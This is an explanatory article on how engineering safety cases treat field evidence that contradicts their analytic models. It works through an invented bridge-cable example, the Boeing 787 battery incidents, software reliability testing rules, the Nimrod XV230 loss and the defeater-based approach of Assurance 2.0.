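# How safety cases handle field evidence that contradicts their analytic models

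## What is a safety case, and what can contradict it?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The operator of the system, which might be a reactor, a military aircraft or an oil platform, is responsible for writing the case and keeping it up to date. *Safety cases*, a guide from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) for its inspectors, describes how a case develops over the life of a plant. Before the plant is built, the case is mostly a statement of intent. By the time the plant runs, every claim needs worked-out arguments and evidence, and the operator must review the whole case systematically, normally at least every ten years.

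*The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) connects safety cases with three British accidents. The nuclear industry began writing them for its designs after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and legislation of 1965 made them compulsory. After an accident at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, the new Health and Safety Executive drafted rules requiring hazardous sites to produce what was essentially a safety case. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people, recommended safety cases for the whole offshore industry. Reportable accidents in that industry fell by more than 75% within a decade, though the reform may not account for all of the decline.

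### The parts of the argument

Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, works through the safety case for an infusion pump that gives patients controlled doses of insulin. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, and this one is too vague to judge until its context defines its terms. The context specifies the pump (the device in a particular design document), the use (the one in the user's guide) and the meaning of "adequately safe". Hawkins defines "adequately safe" by the British standard of "as low as reasonably practicable", which weighs a risk against the trouble, time and money needed to control it.

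The argument is the reasoning that connects a claim to whatever supports it. Hawkins argues hazard by hazard that the pump is adequately safe if the designers have dealt adequately with low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. This assumes that the list of hazards is complete. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), a manual for drawing such arguments as diagrams, defines an assumption as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement". An assumption applies to the whole argument under the claim it belongs to, so a single false one can undermine much of the argument.

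Evidence is the body of facts at the base of the structure. ONR counts engineering calculations as evidence, along with test results, operating experience, data on human performance and reports that validate computer codes. Calculations and measurements therefore have the same status in a safety case, and neither automatically takes precedence when they conflict.

The arguments in a finished safety case are inductive, which means the premises strongly support the conclusion but don't prove it. Rushby found no generally accepted method for grading how strong that support is, so people have to judge it.

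### Model and margin

Much of the evidence in a safety case has to come from calculation because it concerns events that nobody can observe in advance. A reactor vessel, for example, is licensed before anyone can see how it performs in its last year of service. The safety case therefore takes its figures from an analytic model, the calculation or reasoning that predicts how the system will behave.

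Take an invented bridge whose deck hangs from steel cables. The designers want to know how far a 40-metre length of cable stretches under a pull of 500 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 50 tonnes. The textbook formula for an elastic bar is:

stretch = (force × length) ÷ (area of steel × stiffness of steel)

With 10,000 square millimetres of steel and a stiffness of 200 gigapascals, the answer is 10 mm. That figure depends on the numbers, the formula, and the assumption that a cable behaves like a bar. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) requires contractors to record the assumptions, data, judgements and calculations behind a risk estimate so that others can review and reconstruct it. Without such a record, nobody could work out years later whether the numbers, the formula or the assumption was wrong.

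Margin is the distance between the prediction and the point at which the designers can no longer show that the system is safe. In its physical form:

margin = limit − predicted value − allowances for uncertainty

Suppose the limit for this cable is 20 mm, and the designers allow 3 mm for variation in the steel and error in the calculation. The margin is 20 − 10 − 3 = 7 mm. The 3 mm allowance is a judgement that someone has to defend. ONR wants safety cases to allow for uncertainty, but it also warns against combining so many cautious assumptions that the result is unduly pessimistic.

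Other claims are about how often something fails, and their limit is a probability. *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) reports the figures that the US Federal Aviation Administration offers as aids to engineering judgement for airliners. A failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of around one in a billion per flight hour. The figure is one in ten million for a failure that might leave the crew unable to do their work reliably. If an analysis predicts one failure of this second kind in 50 million flight hours, the margin is a factor of five, before any allowance for uncertainty.

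Tests cannot confirm figures like these directly. One aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year would need more than three thousand years to log ten million hours. Rushby puts the flight tests before certification at perhaps a thousand flights, against 100 million or more in the whole life of an aircraft type. He explains what analysis adds with a short formula:

probability of n flights without failure = p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)ⁿ

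Here p is the confidence, from analysis and review, that the design contains no dangerous fault, and q is the chance that a faulty design fails on any one flight. As n grows, the term containing q shrinks towards zero but p does not change, so if p is 0.9, the probability never drops below 0.9, however many flights there are.

The flying record still matters, because p might be wrong. According to Rushby, certification at first has to justify only the early months, when few aircraft are flying, and each trouble-free period then supports the next, larger one. By the same formula, one dangerous failure traced to the design severely damages the argument. It proves that the design had a fault, so p falls to zero, and only the shrinking part of the formula is left until someone finds and repairs the fault.

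### What comes back from the field

Field evidence is what people learn from the real system, or from material or conditions meant to represent it. The main kinds are:

- Surveillance samples, which are pieces of the same material as a component. Operators expose them to the same conditions and take them out at intervals for testing, often to destruction.
- Inspections of the component itself, by eye or with a tool such as ultrasound. They cover only the places the tool can reach and the flaws it can detect.
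- Instrument readings of strain, temperature, movement, leakage and so on.
- Incidents, which nobody planned and which may expose a hazard missing from the list.
- Failure counts over many hours or many machines. These are the natural check on a probability target, and a slow one.

ONR expects an operator's periodic review to use monitoring and surveillance data from similar plants worldwide, so a crack found at a plant in one country can become field evidence about a reactor in another.

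Most field evidence agrees with the safety case. Contrary evidence is field evidence that would be unlikely if a claim in the case were true (how unlikely is a question for statistics). The Ministry of Defence uses a similar term, "counter-evidence", for anything that could refute a specific safety claim. It lists incidents, accidents, engineering work and changes in the operating environment as sources. Changes in the environment are easy to overlook. If lorries get heavier, for example, the safety case for a bridge can become false even though the bridge itself has not been altered. The Ministry also requires contractors to do engineering work that can detect counter-evidence.

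### Four places where the fault may lie

The bridge's engineers now take a spare 40-metre length of cable from the same batch as the cables in service, pull it with 500 kilonewtons in a yard, and measure a stretch of 16 mm, compared with the 10 mm the model predicted.

Nothing has broken and 16 mm is still inside the 20 mm limit, but a result can contradict a model without breaching a limit. If 16 mm is the right figure for the bridge, the margin drops from 7 mm to 1 mm. The same model also supplied the figures for storms and traffic jams, which nobody has tested. The fault may lie in the measurement, the model's inputs, the model's form, or the step that applies the sample's result to the whole system.

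The engineers should check the measurement first. Steel lengthens by about 0.012 mm per metre for each degree Celsius. If the sun warmed the cable by 12.5 degrees between the zero reading and the loaded one, heat accounts for 6 mm of the stretch and the pull for the remaining 10. In that case, the engineers should leave the model unchanged and either repeat the test after dark or measure the cable's temperature and subtract the effect of heat.

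Perhaps the temperature was steady, and a saw cut through the spare shows 6,250 square millimetres of steel instead of the 10,000 in the drawings. With the true area, the formula gives exactly 16 mm, so the formula was right and an input was wrong. The engineers then have to correct the area in every calculation that used it. The same pull on less steel also raises the stress by 60% in every cable as thin as the spare, so they may need to restrict traffic while they work out what the bridge can carry.

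But a cable is a bundle of twisted wires rather than a solid bar. Pulling it tightens the twist, so it can lengthen more than solid steel would, and not in strict proportion to the load. If that is the cause, the form of the model is wrong, and correct inputs won't fix it. An engineer could still get 16 mm from the bar formula by entering a smaller area, but would then get wrong answers at other loads. The engineers need to use a different model, check it against tests at several loads, and recheck everything else they calculated with the old one.

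Alternatively, the 16 mm figure may be correct but have little bearing on the bridge's cables. The spare might have rusted uncovered in the yard for fifteen years while grease and sheathing protected the cables in service. It would then not be a representative sample, meaning one whose results engineers can justifiably apply to the system the safety case covers. To find out, engineers would need to open the sheathing on the bridge and measure the steel, then test a length of cable with the same history. Until then, the good condition of the bridge's own cables is another assumption.

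Causes can also combine. Heat could account for 2 mm of the 6 mm, and missing steel for the other 4 mm. The people looking for the cause usually have a stake in the answer. If the measurement was bad or the sample unrepresentative, they can keep the predicted 10 mm, but if an input or formula was wrong, they have to redo the calculations and perhaps close the bridge. Hawkins lists confirmation bias, the habit of seeking support for a conclusion already reached, among the main criticisms of safety cases in practice. An engineer who has promised that the bridge will stay open has a reason to blame the heat, but still needs a thermometer reading to support that explanation.

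### What it means to set a result aside

Engineers set a result aside, or treat it as non-binding, when they record it but don't let it change the figure on which the safety decision rests. If they settle on the rusty spare as the explanation for the 16 mm, the safety case includes that result, the spare's history and the reason for the exclusion, but still calculates the margin from 10 mm, so the margin stays at 7 mm.

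This differs from deleting the result, which would leave only the 10 mm figure in the file and prevent reviewers from questioning the reason for the exclusion. The Ministry of Defence requires safety case reports to let readers trace the complete case, or any identified counter-evidence.

Engineers can also correct a result. If heat caused the extra 6 mm, they subtract it and use the corrected 10 mm in the calculation like any other measurement, and it now supports the model.

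A result can also stay in the calculation and be outweighed. Suppose nine other spares each stretched 10 mm. If the engineers base their figure on the average of all ten tests, it comes to 10.6 mm and the margin to 6.4 mm. The odd result makes up a tenth of the average, and a worse one would have raised it further. If the engineers exclude the result instead, its size has no effect. The margin would be 7 mm even if that spare had stretched 60 mm, so whether the margin can be trusted depends on the reason for the exclusion.

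The number is worth keeping because that reason may not hold later. If inspectors open the sheathing in five years and find the same rust on the bridge's own cables, they can put the recorded 16 mm back into the calculation right away: 20 − 16 − 3 = 1 mm.

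## How can a real contradiction be told from scatter?

Repeated measurements rarely agree exactly, and this ordinary variation is called scatter. If the bridge's engineers pulled ten sound spare cables with 500 kilonewtons each, they might measure 9.4 mm on one and 10.7 mm on another because of small differences in the steel, the grips and the reading of the gauge. Before treating a result as contrary evidence, engineers need to know how far scatter alone could move it from the prediction.

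### One odd reading and a run of them

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the next single reading with a stated probability, usually 95%, if only scatter is at work. For readings with a bell-shaped spread, the textbook formula is:

prediction interval = average ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here n is the number of earlier readings, s is their standard deviation (roughly, how far a typical reading lies from the average), and t is a multiplier from published tables that is larger when there are fewer readings. Suppose the ten sound spares averaged 10 mm with a standard deviation of 0.5 mm. For ten readings t is 2.26, so the interval runs from 8.8 to 11.2 mm.

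The 1 under the square root accounts for the scatter of the new reading, and the 1/n accounts for uncertainty about the average. Without the 1, the formula gives a confidence interval for the average, which here runs only from 9.6 to 10.4 mm. Engineers who judge single readings by that narrower range will raise false alarms on about half of ordinary cables.

Scatter can't explain a 16 mm reading. A reading of 11.5 mm is harder to judge, because one reading in 20 falls outside a 95% interval even when the model is right. In a batch of 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one such reading is 64%, so a lone 11.5 mm justifies a repeat test and not much more. The chance of six or more in the same batch is about 1 in 3,000. (If one faulty gauge took all 20 readings, they aren't independent, and the engineers should look at the gauge first.)

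Readings can also contradict a model without leaving the interval. If scatter pushes readings up as often as down, the chance of ten in a row above the predicted 10 mm is 1 in 1,024, even if none exceeds 11.2 mm. A gap between readings and predictions that widens with the load, or from year to year, is another sign that the model leaves something out.

The engineers should fix the width of the interval before they see the result, since almost any reading will fit an interval that is widened afterwards. Widening it also reduces the safety margin. If the designers explain the 16 mm stretch as scatter, they accept that ordinary cables can stretch 6 mm more than predicted. The allowance for uncertainty then has to rise from 3 mm to at least 6 mm, which cuts the margin from 7 mm to 4 mm. The same issue arises with scatter limits for reactor steel.

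### Errors that do not average out

Part of the gap between a model and the world is the same every time. In 2001 the statisticians Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed giving this part its own term, called model discrepancy. *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (2022) writes their equation as:

y(x) = η(x, φ) + δ(x) + ε

The measurement y is the sum of the model's output η, the discrepancy δ and the noise ε. Here x is the conditions of the test, such as the load on the cable, and φ is the inputs that nobody knows exactly, such as the area of steel. Averaging many readings reduces the effect of ε but not δ.

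Engineers who leave δ out and adjust φ until the model fits can end up with a wrong value for φ. Suppose the cable's twisted wires tighten and add the extra 6 mm at any pull above 200 kilonewtons, but an engineer matches the 16 mm reading by entering a steel area of 6,250 square millimetres instead of the true 10,000.

| Pull (kilonewtons) | Stretch of the real cable | Stretch from the tuned formula |
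|---|---|---|
| 250 | 11 mm | 8 mm |
| 500 | 16 mm | 16 mm |
| 750 | 21 mm | 24 mm |

More data of the same kind would only make the engineer more confident in the wrong estimate. After 100 pulls at 500 kilonewtons, the scatter would almost cancel out, and the engineer would report an area of 6,250 square millimetres, give or take 40. According to *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models*, Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan showed in 2014 that ignoring the discrepancy can produce estimates of physical inputs that are biased and overconfident.

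Here the false area overstates the stress, so the bridge might get a needless traffic limit. The error can also go the other way. A cable that has rusted down to 8,000 square millimetres, inside a sheath stiff enough to carry a fifth of the pull, would stretch exactly 10 mm, as originally predicted, despite having a fifth less steel than anyone thought. If the sheath later cracked, the stress in the steel would jump by 25%.

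Adding a discrepancy term doesn't solve this by itself. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) describes Kennedy and O'Hagan's model as unidentifiable, meaning different combinations of inputs and discrepancy can fit the same data equally well. According to *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019), the only way to reduce the resulting bias is to know the form of the discrepancy beforehand. In *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, Tuo and Wu (2017) find the method unstable for estimating inputs but more robust for predicting what the physical system will do.

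That is only partly reassuring, because a safety case relies on its model most for storms and overloads that nobody has tested. The practical remedy is to collect different data. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) recommends using several outputs or operating conditions to separate the effect of the inputs from the discrepancy. On the bridge, a second test at 250 kilonewtons would immediately reveal the error in the tuned formula. Cutting through the steel and measuring its area would also reveal it, and there would then be no reason to tune the area.

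### Two battery failures in 52,000 hours

Prediction intervals suit quantities that can be measured repeatedly. For a claim about a rare failure, the field data usually show no failures for a long time, and then perhaps one or two.

On January 7, 2013, cleaners found smoke in a Japan Airlines Boeing 787 parked at Boston. One of the eight cells in a lithium-ion battery had short-circuited and overheated, and the failure had spread to the other seven. Nine days later, a battery of the same model failed on an All Nippon Airways 787, which made an emergency landing at Takamatsu in Japan. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the Boston fire, *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), Boeing had predicted about one cell venting (a release of gas or smoke from an overheated cell) in 10 million flight hours. Both incidents involved venting, and the whole fleet had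 by then flown less than 52,000 hours.

If Boeing's rate was right, the expected number of ventings in that time was 52,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.0052. The Poisson formula turns an expected count λ into the probability of seeing exactly k events, provided that they happen independently and at a steady rate:

P(k events) = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

With λ = 0.0052, the probability of no events is 0.994813 and the probability of one is 0.005173. The probability of two or more is therefore 0.0000135, or about 1.35 in 100,000.

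The two incidents, nine days apart, may not have been independent, since they may have shared a cause such as a bad batch of cells. But even if the first had made the second certain, the chance of the pair would be that of a single venting, about 0.5%, and the analysis should include any cause that can strike two aircraft in nine days. Stopping the count of hours just after the second incident also makes the observed rate look a little too high. The Japan Transport Safety Board, which investigated the Takamatsu incident, used a longer record and counted three events in less than 250,000 hours. At Boeing's rate, the expected count for that period is 0.025, and the chance of three or more is about 2.6 in a million. The board concluded that the original calculation of the failure rate was "probably inappropriate".

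The battery's manufacturer, GS Yuasa, based the rate on about 14,000 similar cells in industrial use, among which it knew of no failures. The NTSB accepted this method as normal practice for components that work under similar stress. But it found no documented comparison of the industrial cells' duty cycle and environment with those of aircraft cells, so nobody had shown that the industrial cells were representative.

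Boeing also assumed that a short circuit in one cell would not spread to the others, mainly because of one test in 2006. In that test, GS Yuasa drove a nail through a cell of a preproduction battery, and the neighbouring cells heated up but did not vent. The battery was at an ordinary operating temperature, well below its permitted maximum of 158°F, and lacked the electrical grounding it would have on the aircraft. When the NTSB and the testing company UL repeated the test at the maximum temperature, the failure spread to every cell. The Japanese board ran three more tests, and the failure spread in the two with a grounded battery.

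### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a general reason to distrust very small calculated risks. A calculation gives the probability of a disaster on the condition that the calculation itself is sound. The full probability has two parts:

P(failure) = P(failure | sound) × P(sound) + P(failure | unsound) × P(unsound)

The vertical bar means "given that the analysis is". In their example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the second term of the formula is one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, so almost all of the risk comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

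A guess of 1 in 1,000 for the chance of a flaw can be compared with estimates of retraction rates. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Longer arguments are more likely to contain an error. Ord and colleagues counted around 30 steps in an influential safety analysis for a particle collider, which bounded one danger at about two in a billion per year. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%.

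"Probing the Improbable" divides possible errors among the theory, the model built from it and the calculations. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because physicists did not yet know about radioactive heating, so the error was in the theory. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test knew the relevant physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

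Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, a flaw in a risk analysis could as easily mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher, but when the calculated risk is close to zero, nearly every alternative is higher. No argument can remove the chance of its own failure, but they note that a second, independent argument for the same conclusion reduces it, since both would have to be wrong. They also suggest testing a risk model on smaller and more common events than the disaster itself. The 787 provided such a test. Boeing recognised overcharging as the only cause of a battery fire and set its limit at one event in a billion flight hours, which no fleet could check quickly. Its prediction for venting, however, proved wrong within 52,000 flight hours.

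The same formula shows how sensitive the 787 figure was to doubt about the analysis, even before the aircraft carried passengers. Suppose an engineer was 99% sure that Boeing's analysis was sound, and thought that if it wasn't, the true rate might be 1 in 100,000 hours. The combined rate is (0.99 × 1 in 10 million) + (0.01 × 1 in 100,000), or about 1 in 5 million, so the 1% doubt doubles the estimate. Boeing had required a probability of smoke below 1 in 10 million, which left no margin for that doubt.

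After the two incidents, the engineer can update the 99% with Bayes' rule, which weighs each explanation by how well it predicted what happened. At the rival rate the expected count is 0.52, and the chance of two or more ventings is 9.63%. So:

P(sound | two or more ventings) = (0.99 × 0.0000135) ÷ (0.99 × 0.0000135 + 0.01 × 0.0963) = 0.014

The engineer's confidence in the analysis drops from 99% to about 1.4%. The answer depends heavily on the rival rate, though:

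| Rival rate of venting | Chance of two or more in 52,000 hours | Remaining confidence in the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 million hours | 0.005% | 96% |
| 1 in 1 million hours | 0.13% | 51% |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 9.6% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 97% | 0.14% |

An unlikely result is therefore grounds for rejecting a model only if an alternative makes that result much more likely. If the only alternative is that Boeing was wrong by a factor of two, the two incidents remain very unlikely under either explanation, and the engineer has little reason to switch. A rival rate can also be too high. At 1 in 10,000 hours, about five ventings should have happened, so if the engineer uses the chance of exactly two, the last figure in the table rises from 0.14% to 1.8%. The engineer cannot choose the rival rate by arithmetic, and in this case has to rely on physical facts such as the missing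 comparison of environments.

### Why good news counts for less

If the same 52,000 hours had passed without any venting, the engineer's confidence would have risen only from 99% to 99.4%, because that outcome is 99.5% probable at Boeing's rate and 59% probable at a rate of 1 in 100,000. That gain is small compared with the loss of confidence from the two failures, which almost refute the claim.

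Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, give the formula for how much clean running a claim needs:

failure-free time needed = −ln(α) ÷ claimed failure rate

Here α is the doubt that remains. For 95% confidence α is 0.05, and −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. Engineers call this the rule of three, because showing that failures happen less than once in N hours takes 3N hours without one. For 99% confidence the multiplier is 4.6. At 95% confidence, Boeing's figure would have needed 30 million failure-free hours, and 52,000 such hours would have supported only a claim of about one failure in 17,000 hours.

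The rule also shows which part of GS Yuasa's evidence was weak. A battery of eight cells needs 8 × 30 = 240 million failure-free cell-hours to support a failure rate of 1 in 10 million. Fourteen thousand cells in continuous use accumulate that in about two years, so the manufacturer could have had enough. But those hours were of little use if conditions for the cells differ between an aircraft and a factory. The nail test was weak even if its conditions were realistic, because a single test in which the failure didn't spread can't exclude, at 95% confidence, a battery in which it spreads 95% of the time.

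For the strictest requirements, the running time needed is impractically long. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, consider the one-in-a-billion target for airliners reasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of a catastrophic failure. By the rule of three, demonstrating that target would take 3 billion failure-free hours.

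Finding and fixing faults doesn't get around the problem. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a military-style command and control system whose engineers repaired each fault as it appeared. Raising the average time between failures 3.6-fold took nearly 12 times as much total testing, because the faults that show up often are fixed first. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. In their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini said that faster computers had made longer simulated tests feasible, and that they had never proposed a fixed numerical limit. They still thought there were some requirements that no evidence gathered before operation could support.

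### How much further testing should a failure cost?

Littlewood and Wright studied a problem that arose in testing software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The owner wanted to show with 99% confidence that the software would fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, which requires 4,602 simulated emergencies without a failure. If the software fails during the test, the engineers repair the fault, and someone then has to decide how long the next test should be.

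One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and require it to pass the same 4,602 demands without failure. This ignores the earlier failure as well as the successes before it, so it is less cautious than it looks. A program that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each demand, and that nobody ever repairs, has a 1% chance of passing the test on each attempt and a 63% chance of passing at least once in 100 attempts.

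Littlewood and Wright's first alternative counts the successes and the failure in one running total. It starts from a uniform prior, under which every possible failure probability is equally likely before testing.

| Demand on which the first test fails | Further failure-free demands needed |
|---|---|
| 1st | 6,634 |
| 1,000th | 5,635 |
| 4,602nd | 2,033 |

An early failure now requires more further testing than a fresh start would, which makes sense, but a very late one requires less. The preferred rule requires 99% confidence that the software will get through the next 46 demands, instead of setting a limit on the failure probability. This also takes 4,602 demands without a failure at the outset, but a failure on the last one now leads to a further test of 4,627 demands, and every failure makes the next test longer than the one before.

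Neither rule gives the engineers credit for the repair. Littlewood and Wright justify this by arguing that nobody knows how much the fault contributed to the software's unreliability. They also admit that their rules aren't cautious enough in one respect, because a repair can introduce a new and worse fault, which the model doesn't account for.

The uniform prior is another weak point, because it ignores what an engineer already knows about the software. Yet the engineer could hardly specify a full probability distribution for it. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) helped to found conservative Bayesian inference, which uses only the part of a belief that the expert can defend and assumes the worst about the rest.

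Suppose an engineer is 99% sure that a system fails on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands, and claims nothing more. In the worst case, there is a 1% chance that the system fails every time. The chance of failure on the next demand is then (0.99 × 0.0001) + (0.01 × 1), or about 1 in 100, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt. This is Ord and colleagues' formula with the most pessimistic value for an unsound analysis. But a single success rules out a system that always fails. After 1,000 successes, the worst alternative is a system with a failure probability of around 1 in 900, which is high enough to matter but low enough for the system to have survived the test. The worst-case chance of failure on the next demand has then fallen to about 1 in 9,600.

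Recent work extends this approach. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the worst-case probability that software will keep running without failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a developer releases a system in stages and uses safe operation at each stage to justify the next, much as Rushby describes for new aircraft. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) addresses the step that failed for the 787 battery. It gives a system separate failure probabilities in its old and new settings, and requires the assessor to state limits on how the two are related before failure-free operation in the old setting can count as evidence for the new one. The method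 was designed for self-driving cars, whose road mileage raises the same problem of very rare failures.

### Can anyone put a number on confidence?

All of these methods need someone to state how confident they are, and the 99% for the 787 analysis was an invented figure. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), the NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway examined twelve proposals for calculating confidence in a safety argument. Only two came with any empirical assessment. Most of the proposers gave a worked example with a plausible answer, so Graydon and Holloway reproduced the examples where they could and then altered them. For nine of the twelve proposals, they found cases with implausible results. They concluded that nobody should use such figures to decide whether to put a critical system into service until controlled experiments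 or historical studies had shown that the methods work.

Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, accepted much of this criticism and tried to fix the faults. In some of the older methods, confidence in a conclusion could stay high after a crucial premise proved false, because the calculation included the chance that the conclusion was true anyway. Nešić and colleagues count only the case in which all the premises hold, which gives a lower limit on confidence. They tested their method on Graydon and Holloway's altered examples and got the results they expected. This answers the counterexamples, but it doesn't provide the validation Graydon and Holloway asked for, because it doesn't compare the calculated confidence with how often real safety arguments turn out to be right.

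Littlewood and Strigini had already defended the use of probability in their 2011 article. They argued that doubts about assumptions and evidence exist whether or not anyone writes them down, and that it is a benefit of the method if a calculation shows only limited grounds for confidence before a system goes into service.

The 787 calculation suggests a cautious way to use such numbers. The incidents were about 7,150 times more probable at a rate of 1 in 100,000 hours than at Boeing's rate, and that ratio doesn't depend on how confident anyone was in the analysis beforehand. An engineer could still think the analysis more likely sound than not only if they had initially put the chance of a flaw below 1 in 7,150. Ord and colleagues cite a retraction estimate at least seven times higher, based on published papers whose authors were presumably confident too.

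## How does contrary evidence enter the argument?

Most safety arguments contain only reasons to believe the top claim. Their authors start from the conclusion and look for evidence to support it, so a contrary result has no obvious place in the argument. On the bridge, nine spare cables stretched 10 mm each, and each result is evidence that the cables are stiff enough. The tenth cable stretched 16 mm. That result doesn't support the claim, so an author looking for support can leave it out without stating anything false.

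Supporting evidence is also easy to find for false claims. A pump that fails once in 133 starts is far too unreliable for a safety case that allows one failure in 1,000, but it works 99% of the time, so anyone collecting records of successful starts will soon have hundreds. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) accept that confirmation bias is a valid concern about purely positive arguments and consider vigorous, sceptical debate the best defence.

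### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft, XV230, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan. All 14 people on board died, according to the executive summary of the official inquiry, which Parallel Project Training reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), attributed the fire in a later speech to fuel leaking onto hot pipes in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression (Haddon-Cave, 2017).

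Work on the Nimrod's safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005, ending about a year and a half before the fire, and cost more than £400,000. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance* quotes Haddon-Cave's verdict that the safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish".

The top claim of any aircraft's safety case is that it is acceptably safe to fly. The Nimrod had pipes at around 400 degrees in the bottom of its fuselage, so that claim could hold only if fuel was very unlikely to reach them. Evidence against this had existed for decades. In a speech to an oil and gas conference, published by the Judiciary of England and Wales as *PIPER 25*, Haddon-Cave said that fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had not caused alarm. He called this the "normalization of deviance", meaning people get used to a fault when nothing bad follows. He also described heavier use of the aircraft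 from the late 1990s, growing maintenance problems as it aged, and a retirement date that kept moving back. The early decades of flying were therefore a poor sample of the conditions the safety case had to cover.

Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes how people missed the pattern by treating each incident as a one-off. They did not ask what fuel leaks on Harriers and Tornados implied for aircraft of similar design. In November 2004, four months before the safety case was finished, another Nimrod, XV227, had a serious incident. Nobody considered what it meant for the rest of the fleet or for the safety case.

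Hindsight makes the leaks look more significant than they did at the time. People could even have taken decades of leaks without a disaster as evidence that leaks were harmless. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reports that the inquiry concluded the fatal fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling, so the earlier leaks may not have followed the same path. But leaks and overflows are both evidence against the claim that fuel will stay away from the pipes. An author who had recorded the earlier leaks as an objection to that claim would have had to explain why the pipes were safe from fuel from any source.

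### What the British defence standard requires

The 2007 version of the Ministry of Defence's safety standard, *DEF STAN 00-56 (PART 1)/4*, required contractors to record operating data to "validate, and strengthen where appropriate" the safety case. If the data might refute the case, contractors had to find out the true situation and, if the data did refute it, make the system safe.

Issue 8, published in October 2023, puts more weight on searching for counter-evidence. Contractors must do engineering work that can detect it, and their safety management plan must now name the most effective methods of producing it. Once the system is in service, the Ministry of Defence requires them to review the safety case against the recorded data and identify where operations depart from its predictions, for example where the risk to life is significantly higher than estimated. They must then "sentence"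 the results, which means deciding what remedial action is needed. They must also analyse both single events and long-term trends, and collect near-miss reports and comparable data from other operations. Together, these duties cover the XV227 incident, the history of leaks and the warnings from other aircraft.

These duties do not all apply to every contract. The Ministry of Defence's accompanying guidance marks each clause as mandatory or open to "tailoring", which can mean waiving it. The review of the safety case against operating data is mandatory only if the contract includes in-service support. The clauses on long-term trends, near misses and choosing methods to produce counter-evidence are all open to tailoring. The Ministry also recommends, but does not require, that a safety case report show that someone has challenged its reasoning, and that it cover the search for counter-evidence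 and how the contractor treated it. The Ministry leaves the choice of method to the contractor.

### Writing a doubt into the argument

One method is to record each objection as a defeater, a stated reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of reasoning. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, based a style of safety case called eliminative argumentation on defeaters. Whoever writes the case lists the reasons a claim could be false and then tries to eliminate each one. Confidence in the claim grows with the fraction of identified doubts that have been eliminated.

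Goodenough and colleagues name three kinds of defeater after what they attack. All three could apply to the claim that the bridge's cables stretch 10 mm:

- A rebutting defeater attacks the claim itself: "One cable stretched 16 mm."
- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence: "The gauge in the yard was faulty."
- An undercutting defeater attacks the reasoning: "The spares came from a different batch, so their results don't apply to the bridge."

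Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, is a stricter form of the ordinary safety case. It keeps the positive argument and adds defeaters, which are doubts about that argument. A software tool called Clarissa keeps track of them. Bloomfield and colleagues let anyone attach a doubt, even one as vague as "I think there's something missing here", to any part of the argument. That part then counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the top-level claim. Nobody can treat the case as complete until someone has dealt with the doubt.

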